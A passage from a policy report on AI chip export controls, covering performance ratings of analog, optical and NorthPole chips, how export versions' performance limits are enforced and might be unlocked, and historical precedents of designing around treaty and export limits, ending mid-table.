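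Real chips show a similar spread. In 2023, IBM researchers described an analog chip with 64 arrays of phase-change memory, which stores weights in a material that switches between glassy and crystalline states. With 8-bit inputs and outputs, it ran at 16.1 TOPS in its more precise read mode and 63.1 TOPS in its faster one, so its TPP is 129 or 505. Research papers can also cause confusion by quoting "1-bit TOPS", which is the speed multiplied by the bit widths of both the input and the weight. The invented chip would be rated at 8,400 in 1-bit TOPS, and an assessor who mistook this for its 8-bit speed would calculate a TPP of 67,000.

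### NorthPole, a digital case

IBM's NorthPole is much easier to rate. It is a research chip for inference with 256 cores, each with its own memory beside its arithmetic units. IBM's 2023 description in *Science* gives 2,048 operations per core per cycle at 8 bits, doubling at 4 bits and again at 2. At a clock of 400 MHz, the 8-bit speed is:

256 × 2,048 × 400 million ≈ 210 TOPS

These operations already count each multiply-accumulate as two, so the TPP is 210 × 8, or about 1,680, and it is the same at 4 and 2 bits. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rack of 288 NorthPole cards delivers 60, 115 and 230 peta-operations per second at 8, 4 and 2 bits. That gives a similar TPP per chip, 1,667 at 8 bits and 1,597 at 4 and 2 bits.

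These figures fall on both sides of the 1,600 threshold, but NorthPole is outside 3A090 either way. GlobalFoundries makes the 800 mm² die on a 12-nanometre process with non-planar transistors, so the density is about 2.1, well below 3.2. The chip also supports 16-bit floating point, and any separate units for that would add to the TPP. About 45 TFLOPS from such units would raise the TPP to 2,400 and bring the chip under 3A090.b. A newer manufacturing process could also change the result, because the same circuit on less than about 525 mm² would have a density above 3.2.

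Like Groq's first chip, NorthPole keeps the model in fast on-chip memory, with 224 MB per chip and a bandwidth of 13 TB/s. DeBole and colleagues needed 84 cards to run an 8-billion-parameter model, mostly with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The system served 28 users at 2.8 milliseconds per token each, or about 10,000 tokens per second in total. One H100 reading 4-bit weights could in theory give a single user about 840 tokens per second, compared with NorthPole's 357, though real GPUs fall well short of that limit.

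The 84 chips have a combined TPP equal to about nine H100s. DeBole and colleagues calculate that running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would take 440 cards in two racks, which have a combined TPP equal to about 47 H100s. OpenAI designed the model to fit on a single 80 GB GPU, so using NorthPole to get around a limit on large models would take much more hardware than using GPUs.

### What analog and optical hardware has done

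Vision Systems Design's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2022) reports Mythic's claims that the chip runs at 25 TOPS and holds up to 80 million weights on 76 tiles. At 8 bits, 25 TOPS gives a TPP of 200, and a 70-billion-parameter model would need 875 of these chips just to store its weights. EnCharge, another US start-up, announced an analog laptop chip with more than 200 TOPS in May 2025. If those are 8-bit operations, its TPP is above 1,600, but laptop chips are exempt up to 4,800.

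Four research results published in 2025 show what the newer hardware could do:

| Group | Hardware | Precision | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University | Resistive memory, 16 × 16 matrices | 24-bit | Matrix equations, radio signals |
| Lightelligence (Shanghai) | Photonic, 64 × 64 matrix | About 8-bit | Optimisation problems |
| Lightmatter (US) | Photonic, four 128 × 128 matrices | 16-bit block format | Image recognition, small language model, Atari games |
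| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Photonic, over 2 million "optical neurons" | Analog | Generating images |

The Peking University result is the most interesting for precision because its cells hold only 3 bits each. One circuit computes a rough solution, a second measures the remaining error more precisely, and each round of correction adds correct digits. This makes the hardware's bit length even harder to state.

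The researchers projected from small circuits that their approach could deliver 1,000 times the throughput of leading digital processors at the same precision. A single layer of a large language model can have a matrix of 8,192 by 28,672, which would fill more than 900,000 blocks of 16 by 16. Running a language model also mostly involves multiplying matrices, whereas this chip's main advance is in solving equations.

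Lightmatter's processor comes closest to a general accelerator. It ran standard neural networks at 65.5 trillion operations per second (TOPS) on about 80 watts, with accuracy close to that of electronic chips. Counted at 16 bits, its TPP is about 1,050, or 7% of an H100's. Lightelligence's 64-by-64 matrix runs at 1 GHz, which gives about 8 TOPS; its advantage is very low latency rather than total throughput. The Shanghai Jiao Tong group reported speed and energy efficiency more than 100 times those of leading electronic chips, but on image tasks suited to its optics. A count of "optical neurons" can't be converted into TPP because it doesn't correspond to a known number of multiplications per second.

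Work on language models has relied mostly on simulation. In 2025, researchers at IBM and ETH Zurich trained models of up to 3.8 billion parameters to tolerate simulated analog noise, and the models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. A group at the Jülich research centre in Germany projected that analog circuits could cut the energy used by attention by a factor of up to 10,000, but it also did not build a complete system.

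Projections like these usually leave out the rest of the machine. If an array takes over work that makes up 80% of a job's running time and does it instantly, the whole job runs only five times as fast. IBM's NorthPole figures are stronger evidence because they cover finished systems. In one test, 16 cards ran a 3-billion-parameter model at 28,356 tokens per second and together drew 672 watts.

### How near this route is

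Analog and optical chips are unlikely to help anyone train a large model soon. Training rewrites every weight at each step, and many flash and resistive cells are slow to write and wear out. Inference suits these chips better because the weights stay fixed, but attention multiplies values that change with every token, so designers usually run attention on digital circuits. Small fixed models are a more realistic use, and a buyer who wants image recognition in cameras or drones could benefit from a low-power analog chip rated far below every threshold.

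China has a particular reason to pursue analog chips because they can work well on older manufacturing processes that its factories already run. If China succeeded in making them, it would weaken export controls on chipmaking equipment as well as those on chips.

Good evidence would be a physical system running a known model of at least 70 billion parameters, with no simulated layers and with benchmark scores close to the digital version's. The speed should be in tokens per second, and the power should include the converters, the attention circuits and the host computers. The scores should stay that close for months, because conductances drift, and across many chips, because a laboratory can choose its best sample. Orders for thousands of such chips from a company that serves language models would be even stronger evidence.

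## Judging whether a performance limit can be unlocked

NVIDIA's RTX 5090D gaming card has the same cores, clock speeds and memory as the RTX 5090, but its AI arithmetic throughput is 29% lower. If a buyer could remove the restriction, the card's TPP would rise from 4,750 to about 6,700, far above the 4,800 limit for gaming cards. An assessor's last check is to find out what enforces a chip's performance limit and who could remove it.

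### Five ways to hold a chip back

The table ranks the methods from hardest to easiest to reverse. The ranking is approximate because a method that is hard to defeat the first time may offer no protection once somebody succeeds.

| Limit | What the first success takes | Cost of each further chip |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits never built | A new chip | A new chip |
| Permanent fuses | A chip laboratory, and luck | Nearly as much as the first |
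| Signed firmware | A flaw, an insider or the maker's secret key | Almost nothing |
| Board wiring | A skilled technician | Skilled labour and some ruined cards |
| Driver software | A programmer, or a mistake by the maker | Almost nothing |

If a chip is built without certain circuits, no attacker can restore them, not even a state. But leaving circuits out requires a new die design, which is expensive, so chipmakers usually prefer to disable parts of a die they already produce.

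Chipmakers can disable processor blocks with fuses, tiny links that the factory alters permanently with a pulse of current. The chip reads the fuses when it starts and keeps the marked blocks switched off. Makers also use fuses to make partly faulty dies usable. The H100's die, for example, has 144 processor blocks, of which NVIDIA enables 132. An attacker is very unlikely to repair a fuse, but might disturb the circuit that reads it. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) expects physical attacks to be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

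Fuses are a much weaker safeguard if firmware reads them and decides what to switch on. Some owners of older processors have re-enabled disabled blocks. Club386's *Nvidia’s RTX 5090D will likely be identical to the standard GPU* cites AMD's three-core Phenom II X3, on which some could enable a fourth core.

Signed firmware relies on secure boot, which lets the chip run only firmware with the maker's digital signature. Nobody can forge that signature without the maker's secret key. Petrie quotes an NVIDIA product brief that describes this check on the H100, along with rollback protection. Rollback protection uses a counter, typically made of fuses, to record the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. The counter can only go up, so an owner can't return to a version it has ruled out.

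If a signed version has a flaw, an owner who already has it can still refuse updates and exploit the flaw indefinitely. A signature also proves only that the maker wrote the firmware, so an export version needs something permanent in the chip that rejects firmware for the unrestricted model. Ansari gives another reason for caution: researchers repeatedly broke SGX, the protected area that Intel built into its processors for sensitive programs.

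Board wiring limits a chip by leaving some of the chip's connections unused. In 2000, owners of AMD's Athlon processors bypassed a clock-speed lock by redrawing cut connections on the package with a pencil. Modern boards are far harder to alter, but the Chinese workshops that move RTX 4090s to new boards have much of the skill needed.

A driver is the software that lets the operating system control the card. It runs on the owner's machine, where the owner can replace or modify it, so a limit that exists only in the driver stops few people other than casual users.

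### What holds back the known export versions

NVIDIA publishes the speeds of its export versions but has not explained how it enforces most of them.

| Product | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A800, H800 | Links between chips run at 400 GB/s | Fuses or signed firmware disable some links |
| H20 | Matrix arithmetic is 85% below the H100's | Fuses disable some blocks, and something else slows the matrix units |
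| RTX 4090D | About 11% fewer cores than the RTX 4090 | Fuses disable the missing cores |
| RTX 5090D | Full core count, 29% less AI arithmetic | Firmware, the driver or both cap the matrix units |

The A100 has twelve links of 50 GB/s each. An NVIDIA datasheet lists 400 GB/s for the A800, exactly what eight of those links provide, so NVIDIA probably turned four off. The Express Tribune reported NVIDIA's assurance that no one can program the A800 past the limit. That rules out a setting the customer can change, but the barrier could still be either a fuse or signed firmware. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guesses at a lock like the one NVIDIA used against cryptocurrency mining, but gives no evidence from the chip itself.

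The H20's published speeds give a better clue. Its ordinary cores deliver 44 TFLOPS at 32 bits, about a third less than the H100's 67, but its matrix arithmetic is 85% slower. Switching off whole processor blocks would have reduced both by the same proportion, so NVIDIA must also have slowed the matrix units in the remaining blocks to roughly a quarter of their normal speed. Without that second limit, the H20's TPP would be around 10,400 instead of 2,368. NVIDIA has not said whether fuses or firmware enforce this limit.

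The same comparison distinguishes the two gaming cards. The RTX 4090D lost about 11% of both its cores and its TPP, as one would expect if NVIDIA disabled the cores. The RTX 5090D lost no cores, but NVIDIA's product page listed its AI performance as 2,375 TOPS, against 3,352 for the RTX 5090 (Lilly, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks*).

The cause of that drop is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* infers a driver or firmware limit from a forum user's findings, and TechPowerUp predicted a firmware lock before the launch. NVIDIA could also have used fuses to set a slower rate for the matrix units, and outside testers would see the same drop.

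The card may have another lock that TPP doesn't measure. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s GeForce RTX 5090D To Feature Restricted AI and Crypto-Mining Performance* reports that the card does not work alongside other cards, even on Linux. If so, a buyer building a server would gain more from removing that restriction than from recovering the lost arithmetic performance.

### The record of NVIDIA's mining limits

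In early 2021, Ethereum cryptocurrency miners were buying large numbers of gaming cards. NVIDIA designed its RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and run it at half speed. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, the limit combined changes to the hardware, firmware and driver. NVIDIA had said that a secure handshake between the three would stop anyone removing the limit.

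The limit lasted less than three weeks. The card went on sale on 25 February, and by mid-March an NVIDIA test driver had restored full-speed mining. Notebookcheck reports that the rate rose from 25 million to between 45 and 50 million hashes (attempts at the mining puzzle) per second. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, notes that some earlier claims of a hack were false because those miners were mining a different coin.

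AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* explains that an RTX 3060 driver lacked the complete code for throttling mining. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quotes an NVIDIA spokesman as saying that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but copies remained online.

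The driver was the layer that failed. Nobody had to forge a signature or alter the chip, and the handshake didn't prevent this because the driver was genuine. An assessor should therefore ask whether the maker has any signed software without the limit, including internal test versions.

NVIDIA tried again to limit mining speed in May 2021, with cards labelled Lite Hash Rate. By August, independent mining programs had recovered about 70% of the full speed. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored all of it on most of the affected cards. These programs ran on unmodified cards, so they probably defeated the detection of mining rather than the firmware signature, but their developers didn't publish enough to be sure.

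An export limit may be harder to remove than the mining limit. A cap on the matrix units can slow every program that uses them, whereas the mining limit had to identify one kind of program. Petrie similarly argues that a system for disabling unlicensed chips would be simpler than the mining limit. But TechPowerUp suggested that NVIDIA might exempt gaming features that use the same units. A cap with exemptions would also have to recognise programs, and it might be possible to disguise an AI program as a game.

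Miners also had an unusually strong incentive, since anyone with one card could earn more by unlocking it. Few owners of a single RTX 5090D would gain much from doing so, because its limits don't slow ordinary games.

### Whether a locked capability counts

The US rule doesn't address this directly. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted any link speed that a chip was programmable to reach, but it didn't use that wording for arithmetic performance. It dropped the wording in 2023, along with the link test.

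The rule rates a chip's arithmetic at its theoretical maximum speed, which it assumes is the highest speed the maker claims. In the 2022 notes, this meant the speed "when all processing elements are operating simultaneously". One could argue that a firmware cap doesn't change the theoretical maximum, because the circuits still exist and work. On that reading, the RTX 5090D's TPP would be 6,700 and NVIDIA would have needed a licence to sell it in China.

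BIS's conduct, however, suggests that it accepts the locked figure. If every disabled circuit counted, the H20 would have had at least the H100's rating, yet BIS allowed its sale without a licence for more than a year. NVIDIA also sold the RTX 5090D openly for about seven months, and its replacement kept the same arithmetic limit. BIS has published no ruling on firmware limits, though, and could change its position.

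Under the most defensible reading, performance should count if someone can still unlock it, whether the customer changes a setting or the maker sells an upgrade later. For example, through Intel On Demand, which Ansari mentions, Intel sells processors with some features locked and enables them for a fee. Circuits behind permanent fuses shouldn't count, because no instruction can make them operate.

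Signed firmware falls between these cases, so an exporter should ask BIS for a classification. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile encourage licence applicants to support their TPP calculation in a letter of explanation, and applicants can describe the lock there. A gaming card that is exempt from licensing needs no such application. An exporter would take a much greater legal risk if it knew its customer planned to remove the lock.

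### What unlocking is worth

A buyer can usually get the same extra performance by purchasing more chips. The cost of doing so gives a rough value for unlocking:

value = number of chips × price × (unlocked speed ÷ locked speed − 1)

Unlocking 10,000 RTX 5090Ds, priced at about $2,250 each (close to the launch price in China), would be worth about $9 million. Unlocking 10,000 H20s at $12,500 each would be worth about $420 million, if the whole slowdown of the matrix units is reversible. Both figures are upper limits. An unlocked H20 would probably reach its 400-watt power limit before it reached full speed.

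A company would have to weigh this against serious difficulties. It would need a flaw in signed code, and might have to stay on old firmware or drivers to keep exploiting it. NVIDIA could refuse repairs, support and further sales. The modification would have to run reliably on thousands of cards for weeks at a time, and many technicians would know about it. For $9 million, most companies would do better to buy more cards.

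A state could spend years looking for a flaw, recruit one of the maker's employees, or steal a signing key. Even criminals have come fairly close to stealing such a key. In February 2022 the group Lapsus$ stole data from NVIDIA, demanded that it remove the mining limit, and leaked certificates for signing Windows software. Those certificates couldn't sign GPU firmware, and nobody is publicly known to have obtained the keys that can.

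Detection would matter less to a state using the chips at home. Petrie proposes that chips produce signed reports of their firmware version, which would let a regulator spot outdated or vulnerable firmware. Ansari argues that hardware for enforcing AI rules should be designed to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. Both ideas need someone with the right to inspect the chips after delivery. A treaty could provide inspectors, but chips sold outside 3A090 usually have no such arrangement.

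### When to use the unlocked rating

An assessor should first calculate what the chip could do with every limit removed except missing circuits and permanent fuses, at the clock speed of the unrestricted model. If that rating is also below the threshold, the type of lock doesn't matter. If it is above the threshold, the choice depends on the lock and the buyer:

- **Missing circuits or fuses:** use the locked rating, provided the maker documents that firmware cannot override the fuses.
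- **Driver software, user settings or board wiring:** use the unlocked rating for any organised buyer.
- **Signed firmware:** use the locked rating for an ordinary company with a modest order. Use the unlocked one for a state, a buyer with state backing, or an order large enough to make unlocking worth tens of millions of dollars.
- **Unknown:** treat the limit as signed firmware until the maker provides evidence or an independent laboratory examines the chip.

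By this rule, an RTX 5090D should be counted as 4,750 TPP if the buyer is a games café and 6,700 TPP if the buyer is a military laboratory using intermediaries. These figures are judgements about capability, so the official classification may still use the lower one in both cases. For the H20, the gap between 2,368 and about 10,400 TPP is too large to settle by assumption, so BIS should require NVIDIA to disclose how it limited the matrix units.

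## Earlier limits that were designed around: warships, missiles and supercomputers

Long before AI chips, some products met a limit on delivery and exceeded it after an upgrade. The Japanese cruiser Mogami entered service in 1935 with guns of exactly the permitted calibre, and from 1939 the navy replaced them with larger ones. Missile designers and computer buyers have also worked around numerical limits. Several of these limits have since expired, so we can see how each attempt turned out.

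### Tonnage without fuel

The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan by tonnage. *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) defines a ship's "standard displacement" as its weight with crew, ammunition and stores aboard, "but without fuel or reserve feed water" (spare water for the boilers).

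The negotiators left fuel out on purpose. American ships had to cross the Pacific, while Italian ones mostly stayed in the Mediterranean, so counting fuel would have left American designers less weight for guns or armour. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, describes the definition as a useful compromise, although no ship ever went to sea without fuel. Germany's Deutschland displaced about 10,600 tons by this standard and 14,290 fully loaded, or 35% more. The naval powers evidently accepted the omission, because the 1936 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, has the same definition.

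The United States used a different provision to build heavier carriers. The treaty allowed each party to convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. A separate clause allowed up to 3,000 extra tons of protection against air and submarine attack when a party rebuilt a ship it had retained. The US Navy read this clause generously and applied it to Lexington and Saratoga, which were new conversions, not retained ships. Each displaced about 36,000 tons, but the Navy counted them as 33,000.

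### Ryūjō, a carrier too small to count

The Washington Treaty limited Japan to 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers. Japan's two large carriers, Akagi and Kaga, took up 53,800 tons of that. But the treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so any carrier of 10,000 tons or less would not count toward the limit.

Japan began building Ryūjō, planned at about 8,000 tons, in November 1929. Five months later, the same five powers signed the London Naval Treaty. Article 3, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, redefined a carrier as any surface warship designed only to carry and operate aircraft, "whatever its displacement". Ryūjō then counted against the quota, so Japan lost its reason to build more carriers like it.

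By then the small hull was a handicap. During construction the navy doubled the planned number of aircraft to 48, which required a second hangar and made the ship top-heavy. Refits to correct this raised its standard displacement to about 10,400 tons by 1936, above the old floor.

The London negotiators also left a new loophole, apparently on purpose. A cruiser with a flight deck didn't count as a carrier unless it was designed solely as one. The United States, Britain and Japan limited such ships to a quarter of their cruiser tonnage.

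### The Mogami class and its replaceable guns

The London Treaty set separate tonnage limits for cruisers with a gun above 6.1 inches (155 mm) and for all other cruisers. It allowed Japan twelve of the heavier type, totalling 108,400 tons, which was exactly what Japan already had or was building. Japan's limit for the lighter type was 100,450 tons.

Japan used part of the second quota for the four Mogami-class cruisers. Each carried five triple turrets of 155 mm guns, the largest the quota allowed. From 1939 the navy replaced these with five twin turrets of 203 mm (8-inch) guns. Historians generally agree that the designers had planned for this change.

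This was legal on both dates. In 1935 the ships met the treaty's definition, which was based on the guns a ship carried, not the larger ones it could be fitted with. The treaty's cruiser limits expired at the end of 1936, before the larger guns were installed. The 2022 US chip rule was stricter about link speed, because it counted the highest speed a chip could be programmed to reach.

Japan declared a weight of 8,500 tons per ship, but the true figure was about 11,000, or 29% more. According to Naval Gazing, the class was probably the worst violator of the treaty's tonnage limit. Across four ships, the difference was about 10,000 tons, a tenth of Japan's quota for light cruisers.

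The London Treaty required each party to notify the others of a new cruiser's length, beam and draught as well as its displacement, so the displacement can be roughly checked against the dimensions. Mogami was about 201.6 metres long and 20.6 wide, with a draught of 5.5 metres. A block of seawater that size weighs about 23,000 tons. A ship of 8,500 tons would fill only 37% of the block, which is very low for a cruiser, while one of 11,000 tons would fill 48%, which is close to normal. This check, like calculating a chip's TPP from its multipliers and clock speed, depends on honest reporting, and a government that understates the displacement can also understate the draught.

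The other powers responded by building similar ships. The American Brooklyn class also had fifteen 6-inch guns, and the British Southampton class had twelve.

### Germany's Deutschland class

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's new armoured ships to 10,000 tons but set no maximum gun size. Germany was not a party to the Washington Treaty, which capped guns on ships of that weight at 8 inches.

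German designers used the difference in Deutschland, a warship begun in 1929. It carried six 11-inch guns and could outrun most ships with heavier guns. Diesel engines and extensive welding saved weight. If the Washington definitions had bound Germany, the guns alone would have made Deutschland a capital ship, in the same category as battleships.

Germany declared a weight of 10,000 tons, about 600 less than the true figure, and the two later ships of the class were heavier still. Although Germany misdeclared the weight, the gun size was lawful, so correcting the weight would have left that more important advantage in place.

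France answered with Dunkerque, a 26,500-ton battleship designed to catch and defeat such ships. Although Germany had built up to the edge of the Versailles limits, Britain agreed with it in 1935 on a far looser limit that effectively replaced them. The new limit allowed the German fleet 35% of the British fleet's tonnage.

### The heavy missile that SALT I did not define

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in May 1972. It barred both from converting launchers for light intercontinental missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant.

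The American delegation saw the problem before signing. It issued a unilateral statement that the United States would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. The Soviet delegation did not accept this definition, but the two sides agreed to limit increases in the dimensions of missile silos to 10–15%.

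The Soviet Union began flight-testing the SS-19 in 1973. It was roughly 50 percent larger than the SS-11 by volume, could deliver several times the weight and carried up to six independently aimed warheads. Soviet engineers had used the space inside the silo much more fully. American critics called the SS-19 a violation, but the US government generally accepted that the statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

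The SALT II treaty of 1979 finally defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or throw-weight (the weight it can deliver) than the heaviest existing light missile, which was the SS-19. The Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of SS-19s by then. BIS similarly set a threshold just above AMD's MI325X in January 2026. SALT II never entered into force, though both governments said for several years that they would respect its limits.

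### Ranges just outside a limit

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance the missile had flown in a test. A single test flight of more than 5,500 kilometres therefore put a missile outside the ban, even if its owner intended to use it at shorter distances.

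In May 2012 Russia tested the RS-26 over about 5,800 kilometres, 5% beyond the upper limit of the banned range, reportedly with a light payload. Later flights covered only about 2,000 kilometres, so some American critics suspected that Russia wanted the missile for targets in Europe. The US government did not declare a violation. It regarded the RS-26 as an intercontinental missile, which would count towards the separate New START limits rather than be banned.

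The treaty ended in August 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it with a different missile. By then Russia had reportedly shelved the RS-26. In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and the US Defense Department said its design was based on the RS-26.

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control group founded in 1987, have agreed on a strong presumption against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of its Iskander missile, with a payload of 480 kilograms and a range of 280 kilometres, both just below those thresholds. It says the version its own forces use has a range of up to 500 kilometres, close to the lower limit of the INF Treaty.

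The regime defines range as the maximum distance the design allows with full fuel. Operational restrictions and limits from data links are disregarded, so software limits don't reduce the range that counts. Under the regime's guidelines, governments should also consider whether a user could trade payload for range. However, the regime has no inspectors, and each member applies the guidelines itself.

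India and Russia developed the BrahMos cruise missile together and declared a range of 290 kilometres. Russia already belonged to the regime, but India did not join until June 2016. Nine months later, India tested a version that flew about 450 kilometres, and it has since worked on longer ranges. Such a quick extension suggests that the original range was set more by the regime's 300-kilometre guideline than by the limits of the airframe. The guideline still applied after India joined, but membership made it politically easier for Russia to help with longer ranges. India still offers the 290-kilometre version for export, and the Philippines ordered it in 2022.

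### How Composite Theoretical Performance worked

From the early 1990s until 2006, US export rules rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Category 4*, the computer section of the US control list as it stood in about 2001, gives the method. An exporter first weighted each processor's speed by the width of its numbers:

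weighted speed = operations per second × (1/3 + bits ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation had a weight of 1, and a 16-bit operation had a weight of one half. The exporter used the format that gave the highest result, as exporters do under the current chip rule.

CTP then added the processors together. The fastest counted in full, and each of the others counted at 75% if they shared memory. Processors with separate memories counted for less as their number grew, down to 30% each beyond the 256th, and slow links between them could reduce their weight further. Unlike TPP, CTP therefore accounted for interconnect speed.

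Suppose a computer has eight processors that share memory, and each has one arithmetic unit that performs 1,000 million 64-bit operations per second. Its rating is:

CTP = 1,000 + 7 × 0.75 × 1,000 = 6,250 MTOPS

That is just below the limit of 6,500 on the 2001 list, and a ninth processor would bring it to 7,000. If each unit can instead do two 32-bit operations at once, its weighted speed is 2,000 × 2/3, or about 1,333. The eight-processor machine then has a CTP of 8,333 and exceeds the limit, although its 64-bit speed has not changed.

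### Why BIS replaced it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) gave this kind of result as one reason for abandoning CTP. Cheap processors had gained short-format instructions for video and sound, and counting them could overstate a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. CTP also did not distinguish mass-market machines from vector supercomputers, which are special-order machines that apply one instruction to a long list of numbers. The agency considered the latter much more important for national security. It also said CTP was difficult to calculate.

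The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only floating-point additions and multiplications of 64 bits or more:

APP = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The unit is the weighted teraflops (WT), and the limit in 2006 was 0.75 WT. The invented computer performs 0.008 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so with a weight of 0.3 its APP is 0.0024 WT, with or without the 32-bit mode. Reaching the limit would take about 2,500 of its processors, or about 830 if they were vector processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the 0.3 weight as a rough approximation of how non-vector machines compared with vector ones across a range of applications.

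The agency had considered other measures since 1999, including processor counts and measures that added memory or interconnect bandwidth. It rejected them because they were hard to define or needed more confidential data from vendors. Those reasons help explain why memory bandwidth stayed out of the chip rules for so long.

The measures treat narrow formats very differently. The table shows how much one operation counts compared with a 64-bit operation on the same kind of processor.

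| Format | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-bit | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16-bit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8-bit | 0.42 | 0 | 0.13 |

### Clusters and low-precision processors

Neither CTP nor APP added up the performance of computers connected by an ordinary local network. If a buyer connected 1,000 of the eight-processor machines by Ethernet, the cluster would have 2.4 WT in total, more than three times the 2006 limit, but the export rules would treat it as 1,000 separate machines of 0.0024 WT each.

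Researchers at NASA built a cluster from ordinary PCs in 1994, and by the early 2000s clusters of mass-market machines were among the fastest computers in the world. They were cheap, and people rarely built them to avoid export limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that it set the 0.75 WT limit partly because of what Chinese buyers had already achieved with such clusters. It kept the controls on high-end specialised machines and dropped them for lower-end ones.

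In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) raised the threshold again, from 8.0 to 12.5 WT, nearly 17 times the 2006 figure (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements*, 2016). The change came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on common export-control lists. BIS did not count whole clusters until October 2022, when it restricted supplies to Chinese supercomputers above a certain total capacity within a given volume.

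The second gap came from the decision to ignore short formats. APP assigns a speed of zero to any processor that can't do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Google's first TPU, which entered its data centres in 2015, therefore had an APP of zero, although it performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Leaving out short formats had removed a distortion in 2006, but once neural networks became important, it meant that APP excluded most of the performance that mattered.

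NVIDIA's H800 performs about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it an APP of about 0.3 WT if the 0.3 weight applies, as it probably does for a GPU. One H800 would therefore have fallen below the 2006 limit, even though its arithmetic for AI training is as fast as the H100's. The H100 performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second and rates about 20 WT. Because software can build 64-bit results from 8-bit operations, that difference is a weaker guide even to how the chips compare on scientific work.

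### How long the gaps stayed open

The table counts each gap from the date of the rule that created it. The second column gives the first clear use, which for a warship is the start of construction.

| Gap | First clear use | Time open | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers of 10,000 tons or less | Ryūjō, 1929 | 8 years | Redefinition |
| Cruisers able to take larger guns | Mogami, 1931 | 6 years | The treaty expired |
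| Gun size on German armoured ships | Deutschland, 1929 | 16 years | A new, looser limit |
| Undefined heavy missiles | SS-19, 1973 | 7 years | A definition that accepted the SS-19 |
| Missiles tested beyond 5,500 km | RS-26, 2012 | 31 years | The treaty ended |
| Exports just under 300 km | BrahMos, 2001 | Still open | Nothing; members accept it |
| Networked computers | PC clusters, 1994 | About 30 years | Higher limits, then a rule on supercomputers |
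| Low-precision processors | Google's TPU, 2015 | 16 years | A new limit on chips |

Designers in the regulated country found most of the military gaps, but American negotiators noticed the gap in SALT I themselves and signed anyway. Nobody seems to have looked for the last two gaps, which opened because the technology changed for commercial reasons and the measures stopped tracking it.

The remedy seems to have depended partly on how much had already been built. A stricter carrier definition affected Japan relatively little, since it had one small carrier that was still unfinished. A stricter missile definition would have required the Soviet Union to give up hundreds of SS-19s. For computers, no export rule could take back the PCs already in China.

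The chip gaps have been much shorter, lasting about a year for the A800 and eighteen months for the H20.

### Where the analogy with chips is weak

The naval powers had quotas for total tonnage, so if Japan had declared the Mogami class's true tonnage, it would have had less left for other ships. A buyer of chips outside 3A090 has no comparable quota.

Treaty parties have to agree on any change, or leave. BIS can amend its rule alone and with immediate effect, which largely explains why gaps in the chip rule closed faster than gaps in the treaties. But chipmakers can also work around a limit faster than shipbuilders could. The Japanese cruiser Mogami took almost four years to build, and foreign observers could watch a shipyard. NVIDIA can reduce an existing chip's performance within months and ship a million in a year.

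A navy designs warships for its own use, so it can benefit from keeping an advantage secret. NVIDIA sells to customers who want to know exactly what they are getting, and it publishes most of the figures an assessor needs. The Iskander-E and BrahMos missiles are closer precedents for NVIDIA's chips in this respect, because they are also products for sale. A Chinese designer that wants access to a foreign foundry has more reason than NVIDIA to conceal what its chips can do, and its position is closer to that of the Japanese navy.

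Designing around a tonnage limit could also make a ship unstable or structurally weak. Ryūjō was top-heavy, and the Mogami class needed extensive strengthening after its first trials. Reducing a chip's arithmetic does no comparable harm. The chip can even become more valuable after it is sold, as new software makes better use of 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, while upgrading Mogami required dockyard work and new turrets.

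## Choosing a response to a chip that meets the letter of the limit

A regulator that finds a chip just under its limit can respond in at least seven ways, and the US government has tried all of them since 2022. The delay in the table is the time from the rule that left the gap to the response, except in the last row, where it is the time from the president's announcement to the rule.

| Response | US example | Delay | What it closed | What it caught by mistake |
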